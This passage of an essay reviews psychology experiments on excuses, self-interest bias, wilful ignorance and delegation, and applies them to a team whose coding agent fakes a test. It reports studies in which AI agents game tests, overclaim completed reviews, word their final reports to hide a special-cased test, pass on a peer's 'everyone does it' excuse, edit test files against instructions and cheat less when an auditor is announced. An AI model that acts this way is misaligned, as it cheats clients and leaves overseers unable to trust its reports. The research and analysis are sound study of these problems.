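The researchers could not tell who had lied, but they could compare each group's reports with chance. If everyone honestly reports the first roll, about 17% of reports should be sixes, with an average of 3.5. If everyone reports the highest of three rolls, about 42% should be sixes, with an average of nearly 5. The reports of those who rolled three times resembled the second pattern. The reports of those who rolled once looked roughly honest, according to *What Provides Justification for Cheating* (Bassarak, Leib and colleagues, 2017).

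Participants who mixed up their rolls by accident would not have favored high numbers. Shalvi and colleagues also found that people judged such a lie as less unethical when the liar had seen the higher number on an extra roll. They propose that people want to lie for money and still feel honest, and that reporting a number they actually saw lets them do both.

Bassarak and colleagues then asked whether people had to roll the tempting number themselves. They had 181 students at the University of Göttingen roll a die for between one and six euros. All the students saw two extra rolls, but in two of the three groups another participant had made them. The students lied to the same extent in every group. Seeing a better number seemed to be enough, even if someone else had rolled it on a different die. Every group saw extra rolls, so this experiment doesn't retest whether those rolls increase lying.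 With about 60 people per group, it could also have missed a small difference between the groups.

These results are the best evidence here that an available justification makes people cheat more. They loosely resemble the refund case, in which the team has seen 200 passing tests and faked none of them, but the extra rolls came up as reported, while the last of the 200 passes is fake. The stakes were also only a few euros, no customer lost anything, and it was over in minutes. An engineer has a whole weekend to think and colleagues to talk to, which could weaken an excuse or supply better ones.

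### Students who use AI to cheat

Few studies connect these theories with AI, but *It's OK Because* describes two recent surveys of students that do. Hawdon, Costello and Reichelmann (2026) found that students who accepted neutralizing excuses, or whose peers cheated, were more likely to cheat with AI, while students who felt guilt were less likely to. Theoharakis, Mylonopoulos and Papadopoulou (2025) found that moral disengagement predicted misconduct among graduate business students in Britain. The effect was stronger in students who found AI useful, used it out of habit or were good at writing prompts. If this holds at work, skilled and regular users of AI may be more at risk of misconduct than novices.

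The surveys cannot easily show whether excuses cause wrongdoing, but the interviews in *It's OK Because* suggest that many excuses come afterward. The paper identified 23 rationalizations in interviews with 20 American undergraduates. Students mostly used them to explain what they had already done, and some had not considered the ethics until the interviewer asked. Fifteen of the 20 moved from one rationalization to another as they talked. One student said that if the AI plagiarizes anything, "AI is the one plagiarizing", which is very close to the excuse "the model did it".

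Some students also acted as though they did not quite believe their own reasons. They argued that paraphrasing an AI's text made it their own, but ran the essay through an AI detector before handing it in. Another student reported feeling guilty but submitted the work anyway, expecting no trouble.

Students are only a limited stand-in for staff. Both hand over AI-produced work to someone who will mistake it for something else, and both can blame the AI. But the students asked the AI to write the essay, so they were using it to break a rule themselves, while staff discover misbehavior that nobody requested. Students also often think they could harm only themselves, whereas a wrong refund costs a stranger money. And staff have contracts, managers and colleagues whose pay depends on the same result. The studies therefore show that people readily make familiar excuses when AI is involved, but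 they are much weaker evidence of how often a paid professional would act on one.

### Permission first, habit later

Excuses probably both cause wrongdoing and follow it. The die experiments suggest that a justification can enable a first wrongful act, and Minor's results with students suggest that excuses matter even more once someone has begun. The criminologist Travis Hirschi proposed something similar in 1969. On this view, an excuse can start as a way to live with one offense and then make the next one easier.

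Paciello, Fida and Skovgaard-Smith (2022), in *Withstanding Moral Disengagement*, looked for this cycle among Italian employees. They asked 1,308 people about misbehavior at work, such as falsely calling in sick. A month later they measured moral disengagement in 638 of them, and a month after that they asked 320 about their recent misbehavior. Earlier misbehavior predicted disengagement (standardized coefficient 0.49), and disengagement predicted later misbehavior (0.32) after allowing for the earlier misbehavior.

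The second figure is more convincing. Paciello and colleagues measured disengagement only once, so people who misbehaved and then made excuses may have been making the same excuses all along. The figures also come entirely from employees' self-reports. Still, we would expect this pattern if excuses become a habit. A student in *It's OK Because* described the end of that process, saying that after using AI so often, "we don't really think about if it's a good idea or not."

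For the contractor's team, the first faked test is probably the hardest to keep quiet about. The engineer needs an excuse, and "nobody told it to" is an easy one to find. If the client never notices, the engineer will have the same excuse ready when the agent fakes a test on the next contract, which could be soon, since agents can do a week's work in a night. But the habit isn't inevitable. Among Paciello's employees, the link from misbehavior to later disengagement was much weaker in those who felt able to think over their own rule-breaking (0.30) than in those who did not (0.77). An engineer who thinks over the first silence before the second contract begins may find the excuse less convincing.

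## Do people judge a wrong more leniently when they profit from it?

Participants in the dice experiments lied to earn money for themselves, whereas the engineer on the refund project has not lied to anyone yet. Like the engineer, most staff who go along with AI misbehavior probably profit from a wrong they did not commit, so it matters how people judge someone else's wrongdoing when they benefit from it. Psychologists use the term "self-interest bias" for the tendency to judge a wrong more leniently when one gains from it.

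### A waived fine and a cheating partner

*Self-Interest Bias in Moral Judgments of Others' Actions* (Bocian and Wojciszke, 2014) describes three experiments that tested for this bias. The first took place in a Polish university library, where students with overdue books owed fines of about four dollars on average. The librarian told each student the amount, then, at random, either collected the fine or broke the rules and waived it. A few minutes later, a researcher stopped the student outside with what looked like a survey about university services and asked how honest, fair and proper the staff member had been.

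In a companion paper, *Unawareness of Self-interest Bias* (Bocian and Wojciszke, 2014), students whose fine the librarian waived rated her 6.22 on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who had to pay rated her 5.30, although she had followed the rules with them. The two groups totaled only 40 students. Waiving a small fine can also look like kindness, so it isn't clear that the students thought they were excusing anything.

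The other two experiments used a more obvious wrong. A later review, *Egocentrism shapes moral judgements* (Bocian, Baryla and Wojciszke, 2020), reports that participants in one of them caught a partner cheating, and judged the cheating less immoral if it gave them a chance to win an iPod. In the other, the researchers first led participants to like or dislike the partner, and those who disliked the partner showed no such bias.

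A follow-up experiment in *When Dishonesty Leads to Trust* (Bocian, Baryla and Wojciszke, 2016) gives the best idea of how far judgment softens. Over a webcam, 113 students watched another student, who was secretly working for the researchers, solve ten arithmetic problems that she was supposed to do without help. Half of the observers saw her solve four problems and then use her phone's calculator for the rest. Each correct answer earned 50 cents, either for her alone or for both her and the observer.

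Observers who gained nothing from a student's cheating gave her a moral rating of 4.34 out of 7, while those who gained gave her 5.70. When she did the work honestly, her average rating was 6.69. Sharing in the profit therefore reduced the drop in her rating by more than half, but the observers who profited still thought less of her than of an honest student.

The observers then chose how much of their own money to trust her with, up to 10 złoty (about three dollars). The researchers tripled that amount, and she decided how much to give back. On average, observers sent 5.52 złoty if they had not gained from her cheating, 7.54 if they had, and 8.57 if they had profited from honest work. An experiment of this size could easily have missed a real difference between the last two groups, so Bocian and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that cheating did not reduce trust when the observer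 profited. Still, people seem to act on their softened judgments. A team that has earned a bonus from a faked test may be willing to give the same agent the next contract.

### Would staff come to like an AI that cheats for them?

Bocian and Wojciszke found that observers judged a wrong more leniently when they profited from it because they liked the wrongdoer more. Liking completely mediated the effect, which means that once the analysis took liking into account, the gain made no further difference to the moral judgment. They also measured whether the money put people in a better mood, but mood did not explain the bias.

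People may also like someone more because they have judged them to be moral, so this analysis alone can't show whether the liking or the moral judgment comes first. The experiment with the disliked partner is better evidence because the researchers themselves changed how much participants liked the partner, and the bias went away, but it had only 40 participants.

If this leniency depends on liking the person who did wrong, an AI's misbehavior might not receive it. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (Lu, Miazek and Bocian, 2025) reports that earlier work found self-interest bias in people's judgments of AI agents' decisions about fairness and of how much moral responsibility an AI bears. *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) describes a study, which involved no wrongdoing, where people's view of how a university had allocated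 topics depended on whether they liked the result, and not on whether an AI or a human had decided. These findings make it plausible that people excuse an AI that benefits them, but do not show that they do so because they have come to like it.

Liking could plausibly work the same way. Bocian and colleagues base their explanation partly on research showing that people pursuing a goal automatically take a more positive view of objects that help them reach it, and a coding agent that gets the team paid is such an object. But they also argue that the bias is useful because it helps people maintain relationships and avoid conflicts, and an engineer has little to gain socially from forgiving software.

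People who profit might also come to like a person connected with the AI. The project lead who chose the agent and set it to work has, in effect, brought everyone on the team a bonus, so the engineer may feel warmly toward the lead and judge the whole affair more leniently. Developers may also be lenient because they are fond of a model they spent a year building. Both points are guesses, but researchers could test them fairly easily by having a human or an AI cheat on an observer's behalf and measuring how much the observer likes each of those involved.

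People can recognize that someone did wrong and still like them. Bocian and colleagues describe an experiment in which young children worked with a partner who helped them get resources but harmed others. The children recognized that the partner had behaved badly but kept a positive attitude toward the partner. An engineer could similarly agree that the special case is cheating and still feel that the agent is a good one.

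### Neither foresight nor a little more time seems to help

People do not expect to have this bias. For their companion paper, Bocian and Wojciszke asked 44 other students leaving the same library to imagine that the librarian had collected or waived their fine, and to fill in the survey as they thought they would have done. These students predicted a rating of 5.07 for the librarian who waived the fine and 6.11 for the one who collected it. The students who had actually been at the desk rated the librarian who waived the fine higher. Those who only imagined it apparently thought about the rule and overlooked how much they would enjoy keeping their money.

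Research that asks AI staff about hypothetical cases, as Roberts and Zarrin did with their overzealous sales agent, may not show how staff would judge misbehavior that benefited them. Interviewees who condemn the agent are probably sincere, but they have not just received a bonus from its sales.

According to the theory behind the early experiments, people first judge an event by what it does for them, quickly and without effort, and can then adjust the judgment if they have the time and attention. Hurried or distracted people should therefore be more biased. The theory also implies that an engineer with a weekend to think might correct a biased first reaction.

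Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *The self-interest bias in moral character judgment persists*, ran six preregistered studies with a total of 1,680 participants to test whether time pressure or a simultaneous second mental task changes how much self-interest affects moral judgment. Participants reliably judged more leniently when they stood to gain, but neither kind of pressure consistently changed the size of this effect. Miazek and Bocian suggest that people need to notice the bias, or see that it is inappropriate, before they can correct it.

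The studies limited people's time to decide and didn't test days of reflection, so they don't rule out that a longer delay would help. But if people with a little more time are no less biased than people in a rush, they are evidently not using the extra time to correct the bias. In the review chapter *Egocentric biases in moral judgments of character and behavior*, Bocian (2026) adds that the bias persists even when people try to reason impartially. Telling people about the bias beforehand may work better, as it did in one of Lu and colleagues' experiments.

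The finding about Italian employees who could think over their own rule-breaking does not contradict this. Because they had broken the rules themselves, they at least had a reason to ask whether they were making excuses. An engineer who merely benefits from an agent's cheating may not think they have done anything to reflect on.

### Hypocrites, greedy people and people who value morality

*Hypocrisy moderates self-interest bias in moral character judgments* (Bocian, Myślińska-Szarek and Miazek, 2024) reports four studies, with between 193 and 713 participants each, on how people judge hypocrites, who break the standards they profess. People's own interests or their group's still affected how they judged hypocrites, but less than how they judged other wrongdoers. If this applies to AI, staff might be somewhat harder on an agent that says it has followed the specification and then turns out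 to have faked a test, though they would probably still be too easy on it.

One of these studies also concluded that observers were lenient because the wrongdoing helped them reach a goal. This explanation doesn't require a personal relationship, so it would apply to software more easily than one based on affection.

The bias also varies with the observer. Bocian and Miazek (2026), in *Individual differences in the self-interest bias in moral and justice judgments*, had 1,473 people judge an unfair decision about money that benefited either them or someone else. As one would expect, greedy people and those motivated mainly by their own interests were more biased, and those motivated by other people's interests were less biased. More surprisingly, people who scored high on "Moral Self", roughly how much being moral matters to their view of themselves, were more biased. Those who also scored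 high on "Moral Integrity" were especially lenient toward unfairness that benefited them.

Bocian and Miazek had predicted the opposite for Moral Self, so the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. It does fit the idea that people rationalize to protect their good opinion of themselves, since someone who cares a great deal about being decent has more need to believe that the money was earned fairly. A company that hires conscientious engineers should not assume that they will be the first to object when an agent's cheating earns them a bonus.

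### Choosing not to look

The engineer has already opened the file, but the project lead has noticed only that a test that kept failing started passing overnight, and can still avoid finding out why. The lead has what economists call moral wiggle room, which is uncertainty about facts, rules or responsibility that lets a person act selfishly and still feel decent.

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) created such uncertainty with a simple game. One player chooses between two options, A and B, and a second player has to accept the result. The game has two versions, which differ only in what the second player receives.

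| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict version | Chooser $6, other player $1 | Chooser $5, other player $5 |
| Aligned version | Chooser $6, other player $5 | Chooser $5, other player $1 |

In the conflict version, a chooser can give up one dollar so that the other player gets four dollars more. When choosers knew they were playing this version, 74% gave up the dollar, according to results reprinted in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009). Other choosers saw only their own payments. They knew that each version was equally likely, and they could click a button to find out for free which one they were playing.

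About half did not click. Among choosers who were in fact playing the conflict version, only 37% now picked the fair option. Everyone who had not clicked took the $6, while 75% of those who had clicked gave up the dollar.

A chooser who doesn't know which version is being played has a fairly good argument for taking the extra dollar. If both versions are equally likely, the other player can expect $3 on average from either option, since (1 + 5) / 2 = (5 + 1) / 2 = 3, so taking the dollar seems to cost them nothing. This would be a perfectly good reason if the chooser had no way of finding out which version it was. The lead can argue in the same way, but only while the file stays unopened, that the overnight change might well be a genuine repair and that there is no reason to hold up delivery.

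Learning the truth took a click and a short wait, so the choosers could have been lazy rather than selfish. Larson and Capra removed this difference in effort by having choosers open one of two folders, one that revealed the other player's payments and one that didn't. More than half (53%) still chose ignorance, and fair choices in the conflict version fell from 78% to 22%. But with only 27 choosers, these percentages are very rough.

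Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, found that whether people stayed ignorant depended heavily on which option took effort. When choosers had to click to learn the truth, 45% stayed ignorant. When they had to click either way, 25% did, and when they had to click to stay ignorant, only 3% did. So much of the ignorance is inertia, and few people will make an effort to avoid an inconvenient fact. For someone supervising a coding agent, however, ignorance is usually the default, because the agent reports that the tests pass and learning how it made them pass takes extra work.

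The most comprehensive figures come from *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in variants of this game. On average, 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when everyone received it.

The meta-analysis also helps to distinguish inattention from excuse-seeking. People who chose to see the information were more generous than people who received it automatically (Vu and Molho 2025, *Reluctant altruism*). If the others had just been inattentive, those who looked should have been no more generous than average. Overall generosity also fell when people had the choice, which would not have happened if the choice had only sorted generous people from selfish ones. Together, these results suggest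 that some people who would have shared if they had known preferred not to know.

The pattern extends beyond a few Western universities. Vu and Molho describe an experiment with 7,978 people in 20 countries, in which generous choices fell by an average of 20 percentage points when people could remain ignorant. People more prone to guilt than to shame were more generous in both conditions, but their generosity fell further when they could remain ignorant. Like the people who scored high on Moral Self, people with a strong conscience seem to value an excuse more.

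Staff who avoid finding out about an AI's misbehavior are mostly avoiding a duty to act against somebody else's wrong, and the game doesn't test that. In a closer experiment that Vu and Molho also describe, participants avoided seeing others behave unfairly so that they would not be responsible for punishing it. When the researchers made them watch, the people who usually looked away tended to punish the unfairness. So a lead might act against an agent's misbehavior if required to read its changes, and may have declined to read them partly for that reason.

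### Sharing the gain with colleagues

The agent earns no bonus, so the engineer shares the profit with the rest of the team, which probably makes matters worse. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*, found that pairs who shared their profits cheated more than individuals did. Bocian and colleagues cite this finding as a possible explanation for the results of their own webcam experiment. The observers knew the other student was aware of being watched, and may have felt that the two of them were getting away with something together.

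A shared bonus also makes it easier to use loyalty as an excuse, because a lead and an engineer who both know about the special case can each say they are keeping quiet for the other's sake.

Group loyalty may affect even staff who receive no bonus. Bocian, Cichocka and Wojciszke (2020), in *Moral tribalism*, argue that people are more likely to see an act as moral when it serves their own group. But when English and Polish participants judged decisions by members of both nations, only those who were defensive about their group's image showed this bias. An engineer who is simply proud of the company may judge its AI more fairly than one who feels that outsiders never appreciate it enough.

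Almost all of these experiments involved tiny sums. In a typical recent one by Lu and colleagues, an unfair decision meant participants lost 25 pence of a one-pound bonus instead of 75 pence. Nobody could lose a job by speaking up or go to court for staying silent, and the people involved were generally strangers who would never meet again. It is hard to know how much each of these differences matters at work. A larger bonus is more tempting, but a client who has paid for a whole refund system is harder to dismiss than a stranger who has lost four dollars.

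The absence of real relationships is probably the most important gap. If people are lenient because they like whoever brought them the money, strangers paired for half an hour have little time to develop that liking. The contractor's engineer, by contrast, may have worked with the same lead for years.

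## Does acting through an AI make going along easier?

The observers in the library and webcam experiments profited from another person's actions, while the contractor's team profited from what a machine did with a task the team had given it. That difference could make going along easier, because people who hand over a task don't have to carry out the dishonest part themselves and may not even have to mention it.

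### Dice, rules and a dial

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this by having machines report die rolls on people's behalf. As in the earlier dice experiments, participants saw their rolls in private and could safely claim higher numbers. For each of ten rolls, they earned the reported number in cents.

The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four ways of reporting. One group reported the rolls themselves. Another wrote rules telling the machine which number to report for each of the six outcomes. A third trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example data, in which the reports were always honest, sometimes too high, or always six. The last group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

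| Way of reporting | What a cheater had to do | Participants who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls oneself | Report a false number | About 95% |
| Writing explicit rules | Tell the machine which false number to report | About 75% |
| Choosing training data | Pick examples that contain false reports | About 50% |
| Setting a goal on a dial | Turn the dial toward profit | About 15% |

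Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial toward profit has only stated a preference and left the rest to the machine, without plainly lying as they would by typing a false number. This is another form of moral wiggle room. It does not seem to depend on real confusion about what the machine will do, at least for the training data. When the researchers asked a separate group what a machine trained on each set would do, the most common answers were correct.

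The drop from 95% to 75% surprised the researchers, because a person who tells a machine to report a six whenever a one comes up has stated the lie explicitly. Writing a rule may feel less like lying because people do it once, before any roll, whereas those who report their own rolls have to lie each time, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

In a second experiment with 801 people, participants in the three machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did so with each method, although the researchers had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people. Among those who delegated, honesty rates were almost the same as before. Many people therefore cheated once they had the dial, though they apparently hadn't sought it out for that purpose. Even a company that adopts goal-driven agents purely to save time could end up with staff who ask the agents for more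 cheating than they would do themselves.

One can object that researchers who put "maximize profit" on a dial seem to permit it, so choosing it may not feel like cheating. Köbis and colleagues got similar results when they changed the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", but the new labels still make profit an acceptable setting. The objection is a good reason not to conclude that 85% of people are dishonest, but a weaker reason not to apply the result at work, where employers also present profit as an acceptable thing to ask for. A project lead who writes "all two hundred tests green by Friday, whatever it takes" is making much the same choice as a participant who sets the dial close to "maximize profit".

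The participants could earn at most 60 cents, and only the researchers lost money. Participants also gave their instructions before any cheating took place. The results therefore apply to staff who invite misbehavior and provide little evidence about engineers who discover it afterward.

### Is it the machine or the vagueness?

Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the die-roll task, both for a human agent and for an AI. The writers described about 25% of their instructions as asking for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Human raters put the figure at 40%, so some writers may have understated the cheating they asked for. The researchers found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the AI than from the human agent.

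The researchers then repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income. A 35% tax on it went to the Red Cross. People who instructed a machine intended it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for those who instructed a human. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and raters who read the instructions could not detect it.

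So people ask for more cheating when they can ask vaguely, and giving the request to a machine instead of a person adds little or nothing. AI still matters because, as Köbis and colleagues point out, machines can be instructed in more ways than people can, such as with a dial or a set of training data, and some of these ways make a dishonest order much easier to give. For a team that types requests to a coding agent, the 25% figure is probably a better guide than 85%. But such requests usually include a measurable goal as well, which makes them more like setting the dial.

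Economists found that delegation makes selfishness easier well before anyone could delegate to an AI. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants either divided money with a recipient themselves or hired another participant to do it. Recipients got significantly less when hired agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants could get a selfish result by choosing the right agent, without proposing a selfish division themselves.

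Delegating can also protect a person from other people's anger. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher let participants choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or pass the choice to someone else, then gave those who lost out a chance to punish. Delegating the choice shifted much of the punishment to the person who made it. It is less clear that blame shifts to software this way, since a client can't take a bonus away from a coding agent. A company can still try to blame the AI, and in court this is called the autonomous-AI defense, the argument that the AI caused the harm by itself.

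People also select machines much as Hamman's participants selected agents. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed participants several agents' past die-roll reports and let them choose an agent. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. An operator who compares coding agents only by how many tests they pass may also favor dishonest ones without realizing it, because agents that special-case tests will pass more of them.

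### An assistant that rarely refused

A human assistant may refuse a dishonest order. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions from the die-roll task and paid them a bonus for doing so. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, these people complied with 42% of the requests for full cheating, while GPT-4 complied with 93%. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%. The gap remained when the researchers swapped the instructions meant for humans with those meant for machines.

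Companies have since replaced the models in that research (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3), so their compliance rates are now mostly of historical interest, as are the results of adding warnings to make the models refuse. The researchers tried a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They placed each warning either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's request. The ban at the end of the request worked best, but even that usually didn't stop all the cheating.

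*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine much newer agents honest assignments in ten areas, from mathematical proofs to protein design, and left an opportunity to cheat nearby, such as a log revealing where a colleague's answers were stored. Average scores, which are mostly the share of attempts in which an agent tried to cheat, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. On matched tasks, two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less often than three of the newer ones, partly because they came across fewer of the opportunities.

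Warnings had very uneven effects on the newer agents. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the request reduced GPT-6 Astra's score from 47.4% to 2.8% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46.0% to 13.1%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 74.9% to 58.9%. Telling Gemini to do its own work raised its score slightly, from 74.9% to 79.6%.

*CheatBench* doesn't show whether current models would cheat if a person asked them to, because no one in it made that request. But unrequested cheating may matter more to the question of who goes along. Participants in the dice experiments had to turn the dial toward profit, so they did something they could later feel bad about. A lead whose agent cheats on an ordinary request hasn't done anything like that, and can keep a clear conscience until someone opens the file and finds the cheating.

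Replacing a human assistant with an AI also removes a possible warning. A junior programmer who balks at special-casing a test makes the lead think about it, and may tell others. An agent that simply does it gives the lead no such reason to pause. On the other hand, Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A lead can hint to a junior colleague over lunch without leaving a record, but a prompt usually stays in a log.

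Köbis and colleagues suggest letting people do a task themselves instead of delegating it. After trying both, 74% of their participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future. Few employers could offer this for long, since companies generally buy coding agents so that staff don't have to write the code.

### When the AI approves

An AI's involvement may also change how people judge themselves afterwards. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2024) examined this in three experiments with 1,259 participants in total. The most informative one used Delphi, an AI system that answers questions about right and wrong. Participants imagined that either they or a person called Riley consulted Delphi before sharing ten dollars with a stranger. Delphi's answer depended on small details of the question, such as whether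 the first word was capitalized, so the researchers could use two real but opposite answers about the same split.

In the selfish version of the story, the person kept eight dollars and gave away two. Participants rated how good or bad the person should feel, and how much praise or blame the person deserved, on a scale from −50 to 50. When Delphi had called the split ethical, participants judged themselves less harshly than Riley (−11.6 versus −20.8). When Delphi had called it unethical, they judged themselves more harshly (−18.2 versus −12.9).

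Dong and Bocian conclude that people favor themselves when they can transfer some of the responsibility to the AI. They had not expected participants to be harder on themselves than on Riley after a warning. They suggest that the warning made the norm hard to ignore, and that it is then difficult to choose selfishly and still think well of oneself. If so, an AI's answer can either give people an excuse or remove one.

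Another of the experiments involved a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian after its owner had chosen an "Assertive" driving mode. On the same scale, participants rated the owner −32.6 when they imagined being the owner and −36.0 when the owner was someone else. They also rated the car as slightly more capable of thinking and perceiving when it was theirs (3.9 compared with 3.5 out of 7). These results are in the direction we would expect if people use the car to excuse themselves, but a difference of about three points on a 100-point scale is small.

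In the remaining experiment, participants judged a selfish split by someone of their own or the other gender. The averages suggest that they favored their own gender only when Delphi had approved the split. With Delphi, the averages were −0.5 for their own gender and −7.6 for the other; without Delphi, they were −9.9 and −8.6. But the published tests for the two conditions appear to be swapped, because the significant result is listed beside the averages that barely differ. The overall interaction is only modestly significant (p = .03), so it is better not to rely heavily on this experiment.

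All of these people were judging imagined acts, so nobody kept eight real dollars, and the researchers, rather than the participants, chose the selfish split. Real money might well make people more lenient, as it did in the Polish library. There was also no version in which Delphi gave neutral advice, so it is hard to separate the effect of its approval from that of its disapproval.

A coding agent's report may affect readers much as an ethical ruling would, though agents don't usually give such rulings. "All tests pass" sounds like approval. A report that explains why one test can't be made to pass honestly is closer to Delphi's warning, and it should make silence harder to justify. The agent largely determines which kind of report the contractor's team receives.

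### What the final report leaves out

Ozer and Nti compared what cheating agents reported with how they had reasoned. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 264 attempts. They recognized in their reasoning 95% of the time that the test contradicted the specification, but clearly explained this in only 27% of their reports. Ozer and Nti decided on this comparison after reading the transcripts, and two AI models did the classifying. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, but on its own attempts it agreed with the other judge about disclosure 94% of the time.

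Some of the other 73% of reports, about a third of the 264, mentioned the special case in terms that made it sound harmless. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the faulty test expected 100°C to equal 210°F instead of 212°F. A summary of its reasoning about one way around the test includes "that feels like cheating". Its report to the user described the result as preserving the test suite's "explicit 100°C calibration expectation (210°F)" and added that all five tests passed.

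Such a sentence is convenient for a reader who would rather not know. A reader who remembers the boiling point of water could become suspicious, but it is easy to take the phrase for a technical detail when in a hurry. If the client later complains, the lead can point out that the agent disclosed it. The employees in Siponen and Vance's study had to find their own mild words for breaking a rule, but here the agent provides them.

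An agent can also pass on an excuse from another agent. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put agents in teams with a scripted teammate. In some teams, the teammate announced that it had faked a test and that everyone does it. Among the agents that cheated, 13.7% of those who heard this described cheating as normal practice in their own words, compared with 3.4% when the teammate said nothing. One DeepSeek agent told its user that it had followed "the team's established practice". A busy manager might easily assume this meant the human team.

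Agents also overstate their work when they have no faulty test to get around. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing collections of files small enough to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though seeing one distinctive line of a file counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

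*BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, offers similar evidence. In 291 of 681 runs with reward hacking, the agent identified the shortcut in its text and presented it as a successful strategy.

Some agents do report their work honestly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research projects that agents carried out, in which the reviewers read all the code and the raw exchanges with the models. The paper reports no sign of hidden or misrepresented results, and says that the agents dropped their more marketable claims in favor of negative findings. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the two Claude models told the user about the faulty test in 238 of 240 attempts. But someone who sees only an agent's report can't tell whether it is honest.

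*A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) observes that users of coding and research agents increasingly read the agent's report instead of auditing its work. Most have a good reason, because checking everything an agent does could take as long as doing the job. So a lead who reads "all two hundred tests pass" and sends the invoice may be making an honest mistake.

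Once the same lead learns how often such reports leave things out, reading only the report begins to look like willful ignorance. This ignorance is comfortable because it looks like diligence. In the experiments on moral wiggle room, participants who stayed ignorant did so by not clicking a button, whereas the lead has read a document and can show it to the client.

Asking the agent directly may help, but not reliably. The agents in Ghosh's coding experiments disclosed a special-cased test whenever someone asked for a final report. Smyth and colleagues asked their agents to explain how they had scoped the review, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. *A Concurrent Structured Record* cites earlier research by Huang and colleagues in which the instruction "Be honest in your response" made agents disclose more in most situations. In one situation, where search results never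 arrived, the instruction made no difference to GPT-5.5, which did not mention the missing data in any of the 200 reports.

### One sentence in the instructions

The clarifying sentence that Ozer and Nti added to stop the cheating worked much better. It gave the specification priority and also told the agent to leave the faulty test failing and explain the conflict in its report. The five models that had cheated did so in 88% of comparable attempts without this guidance and in none with it. With the guidance, agents across all seven models left the faulty test failing and reported the conflict in 279 of 280 attempts. Telling agents that they had already failed several times had earlier increased cheating among three of the models, but it made no difference when the guidance was included.

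The agents were therefore able to do the honest thing all along, but the original instructions did not rank the specification and the tests. By default, the Claude models put the specification first and the others put the tests first. Like the participants with the dial, people who write such instructions leave the machine to decide how the goal and the rule fit together.

Wording can also push an agent toward cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test and forbade them to cheat on it. When the instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Phan and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra secretly consulted a chess engine in 90% of games when it was prompted for the ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which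 no model could do by itself. When it was prompted only for chess ability "with other players", it did so in 15%.

These results weaken the excuse that nobody told the agent to cheat. It is still a good excuse for someone who doesn't know that an impossible goal or a bare acceptance rule encourages cheating. There must be many such people, since most of the evidence dates from the second half of 2026.

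The clarifying sentence has limits, however, because it described exactly the conflict that Ozer and Nti had built into their tasks, and a team can't anticipate every conflict its agent will meet. In the refund case the clock-change test is sound, so the team would need a different sentence, perhaps one telling the agent to leave a test failing if it can't pass it with a general solution. *CheatBench* suggests that broader reminders have less effect, at least for some models.

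Announcing a human check was also less dependable than stating the rule. Ozer and Nti told some agents that an auditor would review every file change. GPT-5.6 Sol then cheated in 75% of attempts instead of 97%, and Kimi K3 in 43% instead of 95%. Qwen and DeepSeek cheated about as often as before, although their reasoning mentioned possible detection more often. In one attempt, Qwen edited the test file despite being told not to, and reasoned that a human auditor "should understand that the fix was necessary".

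For the contractor's team, the larger problem is that a clear instruction could cost money. The client pays only if all 200 tests pass, and an agent that follows the instruction will report that 199 pass and one does not. A lead who gives a vague instruction is more likely to receive a report that all the tests passed, and has a better excuse if the report is wrong.

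## How have teams come to accept software that cheated or harmed in their favor?

The experiments on delegation lasted minutes, and most participants decided alone. A team at work may use the same software for years, and by the time a new engineer joins, the others may have stopped asking whether it does anything wrong. Organizational researchers have described how this happens, mostly in cases that didn't involve AI.

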